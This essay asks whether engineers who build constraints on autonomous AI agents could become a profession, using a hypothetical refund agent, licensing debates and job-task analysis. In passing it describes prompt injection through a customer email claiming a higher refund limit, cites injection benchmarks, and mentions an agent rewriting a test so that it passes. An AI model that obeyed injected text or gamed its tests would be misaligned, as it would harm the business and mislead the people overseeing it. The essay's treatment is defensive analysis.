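# Professionalising the engineers responsible for constraints on autonomous AI agents

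## What engineers who constrain AI agents do, and what a profession is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. It can send an email, edit a file or pay out money itself, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. Companies that deploy agents therefore surround the model with other software, which engineers call the harness. The harness feeds the model information, turns its output into actions and limits what those actions can be. A constraint is a rule, backed by software or procedure, about what an agent may do, when it must ask a person or when it must stop.

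Somebody has to write those rules, test them and keep them current. "Constraint engineer" is shorthand for the people who do this work, though it is not an established job title. It is an open question whether the work could become a profession, as civil engineering did.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The agent may refund up to $200 on its own, needs a human's approval above that, and may never change a customer's bank details. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The harness assembles the shop's instructions, the email and the order record and sends them to the model. The model returns a structured request to use the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet, because the request is only text. Code in the harness compares the amount with the limit, calls the payment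 service, records the result and passes it back to the model, which drafts a reply. For a $260 kettle, the same code would hold the request in a queue until a member of staff approved it.

Rules like these are harder to specify than they look. A $200 limit could apply to each refund, order, customer or day. If the check looks only at single refunds, a customer with a $600 order can send four emails asking for $150 each, and all four will pass. The engineer can prevent changes to stored bank details by leaving out any tool that edits them. But if the refund tool accepts a destination account as a field, the agent can still pay a stranger's account without changing the stored one. The specification therefore has to rule out the unwanted outcome as well as the named action.

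The engineer also has to choose where to put each rule. A sentence in the model's instructions is easy to write, and the model will usually follow it. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), a post on Addy Osmani's site, distinguishes telling an agent to do something from having the system enforce it. For enforcement it uses hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. If a written instruction held in 99.9% of cases and the shop received 2,000 refund emails a day, about two a day would get past it, whereas a numerical comparison in code gives the same answer every time.

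Engineers first test the obvious cases around the limit, such as refunds of $199.99, $200 and $200.01. They also test how the agent handles text written by outsiders. Someone might write in an email that the refund limit is now $2,000, and the model may treat that line as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, cites InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 such attacks, which succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about today's agents, but testers can use the method directly.

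Passing a test once also proves less for an agent than for ordinary software. Liu reports results from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers under a company's written policies. The best agents of the time completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail domain the rate of success on all eight repeated attempts was below 25%. Those scores are also out of date, but the reason for repeating the test still holds. Some failures have nothing to do with the model. For example, if the harness crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, a restart could pay the customer twice.

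Engineers also have to maintain constraints as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so its engineers added resets to the harness. According to *Agent Harness Engineering*, by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had largely stopped doing this, and the scaffolding built to handle it was dead code. The post advises engineers to add a rule after a real failure or to meet a hard external requirement, and to remove it once a better model makes it redundant.

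That advice suits resets better than refund limits. The $200 ceiling reflects how much authority the shop wants to hand over, so it might well remain useful after any particular model's faults are gone. And nobody would want to wait for a first failure before protecting bank details. The refund agent's rules become outdated when the tools or policies around them change. For example, the payment company might add an optional field to the refund tool, or the shop might raise the limit to $300 for December and someone might update the written instructions but forget to update the code.

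### Where "harness engineering" came from

The closest thing this work has to a name is "harness engineering", a very recent term. Anthropic published Justin Young's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* on 26 November 2025, and Liu counts it among the texts that popularised the word "harness". On 5 February 2026, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto wrote in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) that he had grown used to saying "harness engineering" because he knew of no accepted term. He meant the practice of engineering a solution whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. Sometimes the solution is a line in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read, and sometimes it is a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots so that the agent can check its own work.

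Six days later OpenAI used the phrase in a headline. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines, while three engineers, later seven, designed the conditions it worked under. They specified which parts of the program could depend on which others, and enforced this with structural tests and custom linters (programs that check code against rules). The linters' error messages included instructions to the agent for repairing the violation.

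The origin of the term "harness engineering" is less clear than the two dates suggest. In *Harness Engineering*, a memo of 17 February, Böckeler (2026) observed that OpenAI's article contains the word "harness" only once outside its title, and wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post. That one occurrence is in "evaluation harnesses", an older use of the word from software testing. *Agent Harness Engineering* credits Viv Trivedy with coining the term but gives no date, and innerloopai, in *There Are No New Engineering Disciplines*, calls the attribution contested. Hashimoto's post contains the earliest dated use of the full phrase among these texts, but that does not show that Hashimoto coined it.

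These writers' aim, which matters more for a would-be profession, was to get coding agents to produce better code with less supervision. Lopopolo says his team kept few checks that could block a change, because agents worked so fast that mistakes were quick to fix and waiting held up a lot of work. He adds that this would be irresponsible in a slower setting. Refunds are different again, because the shop can't revert a payment to a fraudster the way a programmer reverts a change. Harness engineering, as its originators described it, overlaps with constraint engineering, but skill in one may not fully carry over to the other.

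### Guides, sensors and the missing gate

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, has done the most to give the work a vocabulary. Her longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), divides a harness into guides and sensors. Guides steer the agent before it acts and make a good first attempt more likely. Sensors observe what it has done and help it correct itself. Either can be computational (ordinary deterministic software, such as a test suite) or inferential (relying on a language model's judgement). The shop's written refund policy is an inferential guide. A nightly script that adds up refunds per customer is a computational sensor, and a second model that reads a sample of the agent's replies is an inferential one.

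The check that stops a $260 refund fits awkwardly into this scheme. It runs after the agent proposes the refund but before the refund is issued, so it neither improves the odds of a good proposal nor responds to a completed action. Coding agents can often do without such a check because so much of what they do can be undone.

Böckeler gave an example of the same difference in SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026). She had a linter flag functions that grew too long, and she let the agent raise the threshold for a function if it judged the length acceptable. She could review those exceptions afterwards. This arrangement is sensible for code style, but a refund limit would not constrain an agent that had permission to raise it.

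Tools for keeping code tidy are plentiful, but checking that an application behaves as its owners need is still an unsolved problem, which she calls "the elephant in the room" in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*. Teams that give their agents high autonomy rely on tests that AI wrote, and she doesn't think those are good enough yet. Checking that the shop's agent refunds the right people means checking its behaviour, so the constraint engineer's hardest problem is in the least developed part of the field.

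The gate comes from Liu, whose report divides the harness and the model inside it into eight layers. The fifth determines when a proposed action may become a real one. The layers are his own analytical scheme, and he says they are not a standard. *Agent Harness in 2026* (2026) points out that there is no standard definition that all vendors follow. Liu's example is a humanitarian agency's intake agent, where two people must agree before the agent affects anyone's status as a beneficiary. The same layers apply to the refund agent, though its decisions are more everyday.

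| Layer | What it settles | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Entrypoint | How people start, watch and interrupt the agent | One support inbox, and a stop control for staff |
| 7. Session | What survives an interruption | A payment record that prevents a second refund after a restart |
| 6. Orchestration | How the loop runs and when it ends | A person takes over after ten steps without a result |
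| 5. Governance | When a proposed action may become a real one | The $200 check and the approval queue |
| 4. Tools | Which outside capabilities the agent has | Order look-up and refunds, with no free choice of account |
| 3. Context | What the model reads each time | The refund policy, the order, and the email as untrusted text |
| 2. Provider access | How requests reach a model | A back-up model that has passed the same tests |
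| 1. Model | Which model proposes actions | A full retest before any upgrade |

The choice of harness affects both what an agent may do and how well it performs. Liu cites WildClawBench, which ran GPT-5.4 on the same tasks in several harnesses. The model scored 48.4% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex. Liu warns against treating such gaps as clean measurements of a harness's value, but they do suggest why employers care about the choice. They also make the job uncomfortable for the engineer who sets the approval threshold, whose manager often wants fewer approvals.

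### Who does the work now

The people who wrote the early texts have ordinary job titles. Ryan Lopopolo signs as "Member of the Technical Staff". Böckeler is a Distinguished Engineer who has worked full-time on generative AI in software delivery since 2023. innerloopai, who built a document-retrieval system around a language model in 2023, recalls that engineers doing such work used whatever job title the payroll system listed. *Facilitating AI adoption at Imprint* includes one company's advertisement for a "Senior Software Engineer, AI" to work on its internal agents.

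That is thin evidence about a labour market, and better evidence is hard to find. innerloopai writes that "harness engineering" has begun to appear in job listings but gives no count. Official statistics don't provide one either. The US Standard Occupational Classification, last revised in 2018, has separate categories for software developers, software testers and information security analysts, but none for people who build or constrain agents. Any figure for the number of constraint engineers in 2026 is therefore an estimate.

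These tasks are likely to fall to people in several existing jobs. Deciding which credentials the refund agent holds, and attacking it with hostile emails, is close to what security engineers already do. Reliability engineers, who keep services running through faults, are used to problems like making sure that a restart doesn't cause a second refund. Test engineers know how to check a limit by trying $200.01. Safety engineers, in industries that have them, know how to work backwards from the harm to the rule, which is how one would catch the destination-account problem. In a small company, one software developer probably does all of this between other jobs, and the $200 limit comes from a manager who has never seen the code. Liu thinks that operating the upper layers is now a distinct competence and that training programmes often leave it out. He offers no survey to support this, but it is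 plausible because the tasks are spread across so many existing jobs.

### From a certificate to a licence

A profession is a skilled job with a recognised body of knowledge, controlled entry, shared standards, duties to the public and a way to discipline its members. Occupations acquire these features unevenly, and the credentials that mark them are easy to confuse because their names are similar.

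A training certificate is the weakest of these credentials. It records that someone took a course and perhaps passed a quiz. With certification, a body states that a person has met its requirements, usually through an examination or a review of experience, but people without it may still do the work. Registration puts a person on an official list of practitioners, which may be voluntary or compulsory. If the body that keeps the list can also remove names, it can use registration to discipline practitioners as well as to recognise them. A protected title reserves a name by law but lets anyone do the work. In Britain, for example, anyone may design a house, but only people on the statutory register may practise under the title "architect". A licence reserves the work itself, so people without one may not do it.

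Under certification, the shop's owner could choose a certified engineer to set the refund limits or ask a nephew to do it. Under a protected title, the nephew could still do the work as long as he didn't use the title. Under a licence, he would be breaking the law. Each stricter scheme requires a more precise definition of the work. For a licence, someone would have to specify exactly which acts count as constraining an agent, including whether changing $200 to $300 on a settings page is one of them.

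### How occupations become professions

The sociologist Harold Wilensky compared eighteen American occupations in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) and found a typical order of events as occupations become professions. People start doing the work full time. A training school opens, and sooner or later universities take up the subject. Practitioners then form an association, campaign for legal protection of their field of work, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics. Wilensky did not think that every occupation would complete the sequence.

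By late 2026 constraint engineering has perhaps reached Wilensky's first step. Some people work full time on agents and their harnesses, but it is much less clear how many work full time on the constraints in particular. Liu's complaint about training suggests that the second step has barely begun. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 with Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as co-founders, resembles the third step, an association. Liu regards it as a forum where standardisation is already under way. But it maintains protocols and file conventions, and its founders are companies, whereas an association in Wilensky's sense consists of practitioners, who can set terms for one another and sometimes against their employers.

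DevOps, the practice of joining software development with the running of systems, is a more recent precedent that points to a different path. According to an essay by innerloopai, it got its name in October 2009, years after companies such as Amazon had begun doing it. Within five years it had job titles, consultants, conferences and a certification path, but it did not go on to acquire a licence or a disciplinary body. innerloopai expects harness engineering to follow the same cycle, and only partly concedes that agents have created new work. One example given of the new work is dealing with an agent that, told to make sure a test passes, rewrites the test. If DevOps is the right comparison, certificates will arrive quickly but will be very weak evidence that a profession is forming.

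Andrew Abbott gave the second account in *The System of Professions* (1988), partly as a criticism of sequences like Wilensky's. He argued that occupations develop by competing with one another for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a set of tasks, and that one group's gain is often another's loss. They press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. Each group claims the right to diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. A group with a strong body of abstract knowledge can redefine a problem so that it falls within its own jurisdiction.

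In the case of the customer who extracted $600 in four emails, a security engineer sees abuse of an access control and tightens the agent's permissions. A tester sees a missing test. A software developer rewrites the instructions, and the finance department, which has its own view of who is responsible for refunds, asks for a daily cap. Each response is defensible, and the diagnosis the shop accepts will decide who handles the next failure. Constraint engineers have no settled jurisdiction, on Abbott's account. The contest over this work is taking place inside workplaces and has hardly reached the public or the law.

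Even the vocabulary is disputed. Böckeler told SE Radio that she sees harness engineering as a specific form of context engineering, the practice of choosing what information a model receives. innerloopai warns that whoever becomes associated with the new terms will get the budgets, including those for work that existing teams already do. This resembles the competition between professions for control of work that Abbott described.

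Engineers also face competition from the agents themselves, which his professions didn't face in quite this form. At OpenAI, Codex wrote the linters that constrained it, and when it struggled, Lopopolo reports, the engineers identified what was missing and had Codex write the fix. The engineers kept the diagnosis and handed over much of the treatment. If that division of work spreads from code to refunds, what is left for a profession to claim is deciding what the limits should be and establishing that they hold.

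## Deciding whether the work needs a profession

Plenty of skilled work is done without a profession. Before creating one for constraint engineers, a government or professional body would need to answer a few questions about the work. For the refund agent, the answers are less alarming than one might expect.

The work needs a profession only if doing it badly can hurt people who had no say in hiring the engineer. At the shop, bad work mostly hurts the shop itself, which loses money on every refund it should not have made and so has good reason to hire carefully. But if a badly written rule let the intake agent in Liu's report strike a family off a humanitarian agency's list of beneficiaries, the family would lose its aid despite having had no influence over who wrote the rule.

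The work needs a profession only if employers and clients are also bad at judging it, since otherwise they could hire someone better. They can't tell a bad constraint from a good one until somebody tests it. The shop's owner can see that refunds go out on time, but she can't see that the limit applies only to single refunds until a customer gets around it by asking for four refunds in separate emails.

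There is also little point in examining engineers individually if any competent developer using the vendor's default settings would produce the same result. The choices in the refund agent, such as whether to set a limit per order or per day, suggest that it does matter who makes them, although better defaults could leave engineers with fewer such choices.

Even if all of that holds, a profession might be the wrong remedy. Examiners need knowledge settled enough that exam answers will still be correct when the candidate starts work. Regulating the company that deploys the agent, or the agent itself, might also be better, because the engineer is an employee who controls neither the budget nor the launch date.

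### Sharma's proposal

The fullest argument for a profession comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She writes about AI engineers in general, but mostly has in mind those who train and test models. She opens with the hundreds of medical AI tools that developers produced within months early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some of which hospitals put to use. Reviewers then found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them. Sharma writes that none was ready for real patients, although her footnotes cite a review of 731 systems that found five that predicted adequately. She blames the failures on poor engineering, and considers it an ethical error to have sold half-finished tools to desperate hospitals.

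She traces such errors to companies' incentives. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, firms that had withheld similar technology over safety concerns released it, because waiting meant losing the market. Google had earlier built a tool that identified strangers by their faces and withheld it as too dangerous, but Clearview AI released a similar one. Careful engineering costs money, and much of the harm from careless engineering falls on people who aren't customers. Customers can't fix this by choosing better products, because they can't inspect a model any more than they can inspect a pill.

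Sharma argues that the usual remedies, lawsuits and regulation, aren't enough on their own, though she doesn't want to abolish them. People who sue over harm from AI must show a concrete injury and trace it to a system whose workings nobody can reconstruct. Regulators write rules slowly, can't match industry salaries and are open to capture by the companies they regulate. She gives the example of legal thresholds based on the computing power that goes into a model. The thresholds covered none of the widely available models when lawmakers adopted them, though many of those models were already causing harm.

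Sharma would also require a licence to build commercial AI products. Academic research and open-source work would stay outside the scheme, just as a doctor doing laboratory research isn't practising medicine. AI degrees would have to include safety and ethics, which very few now require. Practitioners would write the technical and ethical standards and keep them current. Engineers could then cite those standards to refuse an order, such as one to meet a launch date, just as a doctor can refuse a hospital's order to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice.

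American states license most professions, but she wants a single federal board because AI products cross state borders. The board would first decide what counts as AI engineering. She thinks training a model must count, but leaves open whether compiling the data does. Boards dominated by doctors have kept competitors out of medicine, so she wants this board to include lay members and suggests giving non-practising members as many seats as practising ones.

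Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, whose penalties would range from extra training and fines to loss of the licence. Sharma concedes that medical boards are short of money and tolerate poor work. She would fund the engineering board properly and make its disciplinary process transparent, and she would consider giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. She also wants legislators to keep the standards out of statutes, where they would become outdated.

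This design depends mostly on the engineer's power to refuse, which is also its least certain part. A doctor can refuse because the hospital can't replace her with someone unlicensed and because most other doctors would refuse too. An AI company might find another licensed engineer who would agree. Sharma gives no figures on how often licensed engineers in other fields refuse. Her evidence is mainly the history of medicine and accounting, which improved as they professionalised. But bacteriology was also developing at the time, so it is hard to say how much of medicine's improvement came from licensing.

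### From AI engineers to constraint engineers

Much of this argument is weaker when applied only to the engineers responsible for constraints. The engineers Sharma describes choose training data and adjust models. The person who configures the refund agent does neither, so licensing that person would not address many of the harms Sharma lists, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people of colour.

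Anyone who uses Sharma's argument also has to address her low opinion of guardrails. She thinks that engineers must build safety in from the start, and that fixes added at the end are often useless. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, a shorter version of the proposal, Sharma (2023) wrote that people can jailbreak added safeguards fairly easily, meaning that they find inputs that get round them. Most constraints on agents are added safeguards. Her objection applies fully to a constraint written as a sentence in the model's instructions, but much less to the $200 check, which a persuasive email can't change. However, the check can't make the agent fair. If the model treats complaints in poor English as less believable, it will refuse those refunds, which a limit on payments does nothing to prevent, and the constraint engineer may have no way of correcting it.

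Sharma also hopes that portable licences would help engineers leave the few companies that dominate AI and set up on their own. That matters less for engineers who work on constraints, because they are needed wherever someone deploys an agent, including in shops, banks and ministries with no power over the AI market. The problem for these employers is telling good applicants from bad ones, and certification might solve much of it without a licence.

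The conflict between the engineer and the manager who wants fewer approvals remains when the profession is limited to engineers responsible for constraints. It may even be sharper, because many constraints are meant to slow the business down. But a manager can take control of a constraint away from an engineer more easily than control of a training run. If only licensed people may edit the code that contains a limit, the manager can ask for a settings page and change the limit there. The board could require a licence to use the settings page too, but then it would be licensing managers.

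### Which comes first, the standards or the profession?

Sharma's article answers one critic by name, Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) asks when courts should judge workers by the customs of their own field instead of by what a jury finds reasonable. It sets three conditions: the work must call for judgement because its science is inexact, bad outcomes must be unavoidable even when the work is competent, and society must need the service badly enough to put up with those outcomes. Sharma describes Choi as sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers because the field is young and lacks agreed standards, which isn't quite his argument. On his test, disagreement among experts counts in favour of treating the work as a profession, because if the experts could agree on a baseline, a jury could apply it and the courts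 would have no reason to defer to them.

Choi's main doubts about treating AI modellers as professionals are that their work may become standardised and that society could still do without it. In practice, modellers choose from a short list of options that have worked before, and they can measure errors on test data more easily than software developers can measure theirs. On whether society needs AI, he compares it with aviation in the early twentieth century, when American law treated flying as an abnormally dangerous activity and made operators pay for crashes however careful they had been. He argued in 2020 that software developers should count as professionals, but he finds AI modellers a closer case and would have the courts apply strict liability for now.

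Choi says people write every line of conventional software to direct what happens next, whereas data shapes a model. He doesn't discuss what this means for constraint engineers, whose harness is mostly conventional software. The harness can fail anywhere, and a successful test at $200.01 doesn't show what would happen in a crash halfway through a payment. Constraint engineers therefore face the uncertainty that Choi finds throughout software, and they also have to contain a model that someone else built. They probably have a stronger claim than the modellers on inexactness and unavoidable failure, but their claim on need is weaker. If the shop switched its agent off for a week, staff would still issue the refunds by hand, though late. That won't be true of every agent, and for some it may have stopped being true since Choi wrote.

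Sharma argues that a profession would produce the missing standards, and she sees the field's youth and disagreements as reasons to professionalise. *Setting a Higher Bar* describes how professional standards start as crude warnings against the worst practices and grow more refined. One of her examples was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. President Biden's executive order on AI had just taken up the practice, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which lends some support to her view that engineers shouldn't rely on governments to maintain their standards. The history of medicine also supports her, since American doctors began campaigning for licences in the nineteenth century, when medical training was so poor that, by her account, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write.

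Examiners must be able to fail bad candidates from the first day of licensing. If the field disagrees about what good work is, they will enforce their own side of the disagreement. Sharma's model of a proper standard is the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which thousands of experts worked on for six years. That is longer than agents built on language models have been on the market. A crude minimum standard, such as a rule that no agent may change its own limits, would be quicker to write, but a customer or an insurer can insist on a rule like that even if nobody holds a licence.

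### What an American committee decided about cybersecurity

Cybersecurity faced the same choice earlier. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) found that the work required specialised knowledge and intensive training but had not yet formed specific professions. The committee thought technologies and threats were changing too fast to risk the rigidity of professional status, and that new barriers to entry would worsen an existing shortage of workers. It also thought the field too varied to be a single profession, and expected some parts to be ready to professionalise before others.

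It recommended professionalising an occupation only when three conditions hold. The occupation must have well-defined and stable characteristics, including stable knowledge, stable roles with clear boundaries, career ladders and agreed ethical standards. There must be credible evidence of deficiencies in the workforce, such as missing skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or worries about accountability. The benefits must also outweigh the costs. Barriers to entry reduce the supply of workers. A credential gives an employer some information about a candidate, but it can create false certainty about who suits the job. Standards may be out of date by the time people agree on them, or may discourage practitioners from learning anything beyond them.

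Sharma and the committee agree that the technology moves quickly but draw opposite conclusions. She would let practitioners set the rules because they are faster than legislators, while the committee preferred to wait. Both could be right, since a professional body may well move faster than Congress but still more slowly than the technology.

The verdict seems to have held for the field as a whole. The United States has not made cybersecurity a licensed profession, and people still enter it through degrees, voluntary certificates and experience. Britain has gone further. The UK Cyber Security Council awards professional titles under a royal charter, one specialism at a time. This fits the committee's expectation that parts of the field would mature separately. It does not prove that waiting was wise, because nobody knows how many breaches a licensed workforce would have prevented.

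In late 2026, constraint engineers partly meet the committee's criterion of stable knowledge. Testing either side of a limit and making sure that a payment can't run twice are practices older than agents, and they will probably outlast today's models. But knowledge of how one model behaves can go out of date in months. Constraint engineers lack stable roles while the work is spread over several existing jobs, and there isn't much of a career ladder. The nearest thing they have to agreed ethical standards is a general computing code such as the Association for Computing Machinery's, which Sharma calls threadbare compared with doctors' guidelines.

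Evidence of deficiencies is harder to weigh. Liu remarks that training programmes often leave out the upper layers of the harness, and Sharma cites a finding that only a third of developers know how to test AI systems properly for risks, but neither source is about constraint engineers in particular. When an agent gets past its limits, a constraint has failed, but the engineer may have been competent and had only two days to write it. Doubts about legitimacy hardly arise yet, because so few people claim the title that there are no unqualified practitioners to exclude.

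The case for a profession is strongest on the criterion of accountability. At the shop, a manager picked the $200 limit without seeing the code, a developer wrote the check without choosing the limit, and a vendor supplied the refund tool with its account field. If money goes to the wrong place, each can blame the other two. It would take a survey to show how common this problem is.

The drawbacks of professionalising this work mostly favour waiting. If only licensed engineers could set limits on agents, the shop might not hire one. It might instead run the agent on the vendor's defaults, which nobody had checked against the shop's refund policy, and end up less safe than before. A credential could also give the owner too much confidence if the engineer's examination had covered a different harness and an older model. A standard can also keep a workaround in use after it is no longer needed.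 If an examining body had made the resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compulsory, engineers would soon have been maintaining dead code.

By these criteria, a compulsory scheme would be premature. For cybersecurity, the committee suggested encouraging credentials without requiring them, so that quality could rise over time without severely limiting the supply of practitioners. That approach suits constraint engineers fairly well, but it doesn't help the family on the humanitarian agency's list, because the family has no say in which engineer is chosen.

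### Regulating the company or the product instead

To protect that family without licensing engineers, a government could license companies, approve products or make companies pay for harm regardless of fault. These approaches would work differently if the shop raised its refund limit to $300 for December.

| Approach | Effect of raising the limit to $300 | Does it need agreed standards? |
|---|---|---|
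| Licence for the engineer | A licensed person must make or approve the change | Yes, to examine and discipline people |
| Licence for the company | The shop follows its own procedure, which a regulator may inspect | Yes, for procedures |
| Approval of the product | Either the agent needs a new approval or the limit lies outside the approval | Yes, for testing the product |
| Strict liability | Nothing, until someone suffers a loss | No |

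Sharma opposes licensing companies because high compliance costs favour big firms, and she finds it telling that the AI industry has supported a new agency to license AI systems. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, she adds that boards and executives lack the expertise to know which of their plans are feasible. For constraints, though, there are good reasons to regulate the company. The company decides how many people staff the approval queue, how long testing lasts and whether a manager may change a limit alone. A regulator with power over the company's licence can reverse decisions that a licensed engineer can only object to. But too many companies run agents for a regulator to license them all, so in practice this approach would cover the vendors and perhaps industries such as banking, where firms already need a licence.

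Product approval works best when the product stays the same. The United States approves medicines before sale, a system Sharma traces to a drug that killed more than a hundred people. A pill doesn't change after it goes on sale, but the refund agent changes whenever the shop edits its policy, the payment company adds a field or the vendor replaces the model. Choi similarly finds it unclear how anyone should validate changes to models that developers keep updating with new data. A regulator could approve the harness as sold, checking for instance that no refund can skip the approval queue. The approval would still miss the mistake involving the customer with four emails, because it was in the shop's own settings.

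The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach, with obligations that depend on how risky a system is. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) criticises such efforts for focusing on the technology and drawing attention away from the people who design, test and maintain it. Standards were missing here too when Choi wrote *AI Malpractice*, because the private bodies that were supposed to spell out the Act's obligations had not yet done so.

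Strict liability needs no standards, which makes it very attractive while the field is unsettled. If an agent does damage, the company pays, however careful its engineers were, so the company has to work out for itself how much careful engineering is worth. A review of *AI Malpractice* on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, supports Choi's preference for strict liability in the near term. Sharma objects that holding companies liable for unsafe products comes too late and leaves victims to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Strict liability partly answers this objection, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. It would still do little for the family, who may never learn that an agent made the decision.

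Governments can also combine these approaches. In American aviation, the regulator approves aircraft designs, certifies airlines and licenses the mechanics who sign off repairs. The mechanic's licence is useful because each repair slightly changes an approved aircraft, and neither the manufacturer nor the airline's head office is there to watch. Whoever edits an agent's limits after launch is in much the same position. But the mechanic works from a manual that the manufacturer wrote and the regulator accepts, and constraint engineers don't have an equivalent yet.

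## Defining the work and the knowledge it requires

Before anyone can write a manual or an examination for constraint engineers, someone has to establish what their work involves. Certifying bodies do this through job-task analysis. Questionmark's *Job Practice Task Competency Analysis* (2021), a set of slides from a company that sells testing software, describes the American accreditation rule that requires certification programmes to have such an analysis and publish a summary of it. The rule protects candidates as well as the public, because an examination that can keep people out of a job should reflect the work they would do.

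### From interviews to weights

A certifying body begins the analysis by interviewing practitioners, or by bringing a group of them together with a specialist in testing, to draw up a list of tasks. Each task should be about as specific as "tests each spending limit just below, at and just above its value"; "keeps the agent safe" is too vague. The body then sends the list to a larger sample of practitioners, who rate every task. Importance and frequency are the classic pair of ratings, according to *Verification of Occupation* (2019), guidance from CETE, a centre at Ohio State University. The guidance advises against asking for more than three ratings, and suggests hiding a repeated or impossible task in the list to catch people who tick boxes without reading.

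The body then turns the ratings into weights, which set each task's share of the training and the examination. Suppose a survey of constraint engineers covers four broad tasks. Respondents rate how often they do each one, and how much harm follows if they do it badly, on scales of 1 to 5. These are invented results, using the most common answer for each task:

| Task | Frequency | Consequence | Product | Weight |
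|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying constraints | 3 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Testing them | 4 | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| Maintaining them | 5 | 4 | 20 | 33% |
| Responding to incidents | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8% |

The products add up to 60, and each task's weight is its share of that total. A 100-question examination would have about eight questions on incidents, so a candidate who knew nothing about them could still score about 92.

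### Why rare work gets too little weight

The shop's engineer may face one serious incident a year. For example, someone might discover that the refund tool accepts any destination account and use it to take money. The engineer would have to stop the agent without leaving payments half made, preserve the records and work out which refunds were fraudulent. This task scores highest for consequence in the survey, yet it has a quarter of the weight of routine maintenance.

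How often engineers do a task is a poor guide here, because they get more chances to correct their mistakes in everyday work. An engineer who writes weak tests will probably hear about it within weeks, but one who handles incidents badly may not find out until the first real incident.

The weights also depend on how the frequency scale is numbered. *A Comparison of Subject Matter Experts' Perceptions and Job Analysis Surveys* (Wyse and Babcock, 2018) examines surveys of medical imaging staff in which the frequency labels were "yearly", "quarterly", "monthly", "weekly" and "daily". If the invented survey used those labels, a 5 would mean about 250 times a working year and a 1 would mean once. Multiplying consequence by those counts would give maintenance about three-quarters of the weight and incidents less than half of one per cent. The respondents' answers are the same, so the 8% came partly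 from the numbering. Wyse and Babcock warn against averaging such ratings, because they put answers in order without showing how far apart they are. Multiplying the ratings has the same problem.

Certifying bodies can correct for this. WOCNCB's *Role Delineation* describes how a nursing board collected separate ratings for importance, criticality and frequency, which lets a board identify rare but critical tasks before combining the ratings. If the constraint engineers' board dropped frequency, incidents would rise to 26% and maintenance would fall to 21%. That probably goes too far, since engineers spend most of the week on maintenance. A simpler correction is to guarantee critical tasks a minimum share, say 15%, or to require candidates to pass the part on incidents separately.

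The weights for training should differ again. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Defining Content Domain (Part I)* treats course design and test weighting as different uses of job analysis results, and describes a method that also rates difficulty. Incident response might take up 15% of the examination but a third of the course, because it is hard to learn and engineers get little practice at it on the job.

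### Finding the people to ask

Wyse and Babcock could draw random samples of practitioners from a certifying organisation's database, and between 24% and 30% of the surveys came back usable. Nobody has a list of constraint engineers to sample from. When a field is small or hard to survey, certifying bodies often rely on a committee of experts alone.

Wyse and Babcock tested this by asking five committees to judge, for each task, whether at least 40% of practitioners were responsible for it, roughly the organisation's threshold for including it. The committees' judgements matched the survey no better than if they had answered yes every time. When they were wrong, they mostly underestimated how many people did the task, so a list based on their judgement alone would have been too short.

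A committee of constraint engineers might well do worse than one in medical imaging, which is a settled occupation. Eight engineers from AI companies could leave out the problem of the destination account because security teams handle such problems at their companies. The 40% threshold also suits a single occupation better than work shared by several. If security engineers, testers and developers each do a different quarter of the job, few tasks will reach 40%. Wyse and Babcock note that certifying bodies make exceptions for critical tasks that few people do, and a board for constraint engineers would need to make many such exceptions.

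Even a good survey records current practice, including its faults. If hardly anyone rehearses incidents, respondents will give rehearsal a low rating. The committee can still add it, but should say which tasks came from the survey and which from its own view of good practice. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for NCCA Standard 14* (2015) already says the report on an analysis should state who the survey was meant to reach, how many people replied and how representative they were.

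### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that ages

Whoever defines the profession still has to work out from the list of tasks what engineers need to know. It helps to separate knowledge that will stay useful after today's models are replaced from details specific to those models.

| Lasting knowledge | In the refund agent | What ages alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis: working back from a harm to its causes | Starting from "a stranger receives the money" and finding the account field | The ways in which current models tend to go wrong |
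| Least privilege: giving each part only the access it needs | A refund tool that can pay only the original card | The permission settings of one harness |
| Test statistics: judging what a set of results can prove | Deciding how many clean runs are enough | Any score for a particular model |
| Change control: reviewing and recording every change | Updating the written policy and the code together | The vendor's current release process |
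| Human factors: how people behave around machines | Noticing that staff approve the 80th request without reading it | The layout of this year's approval screen |

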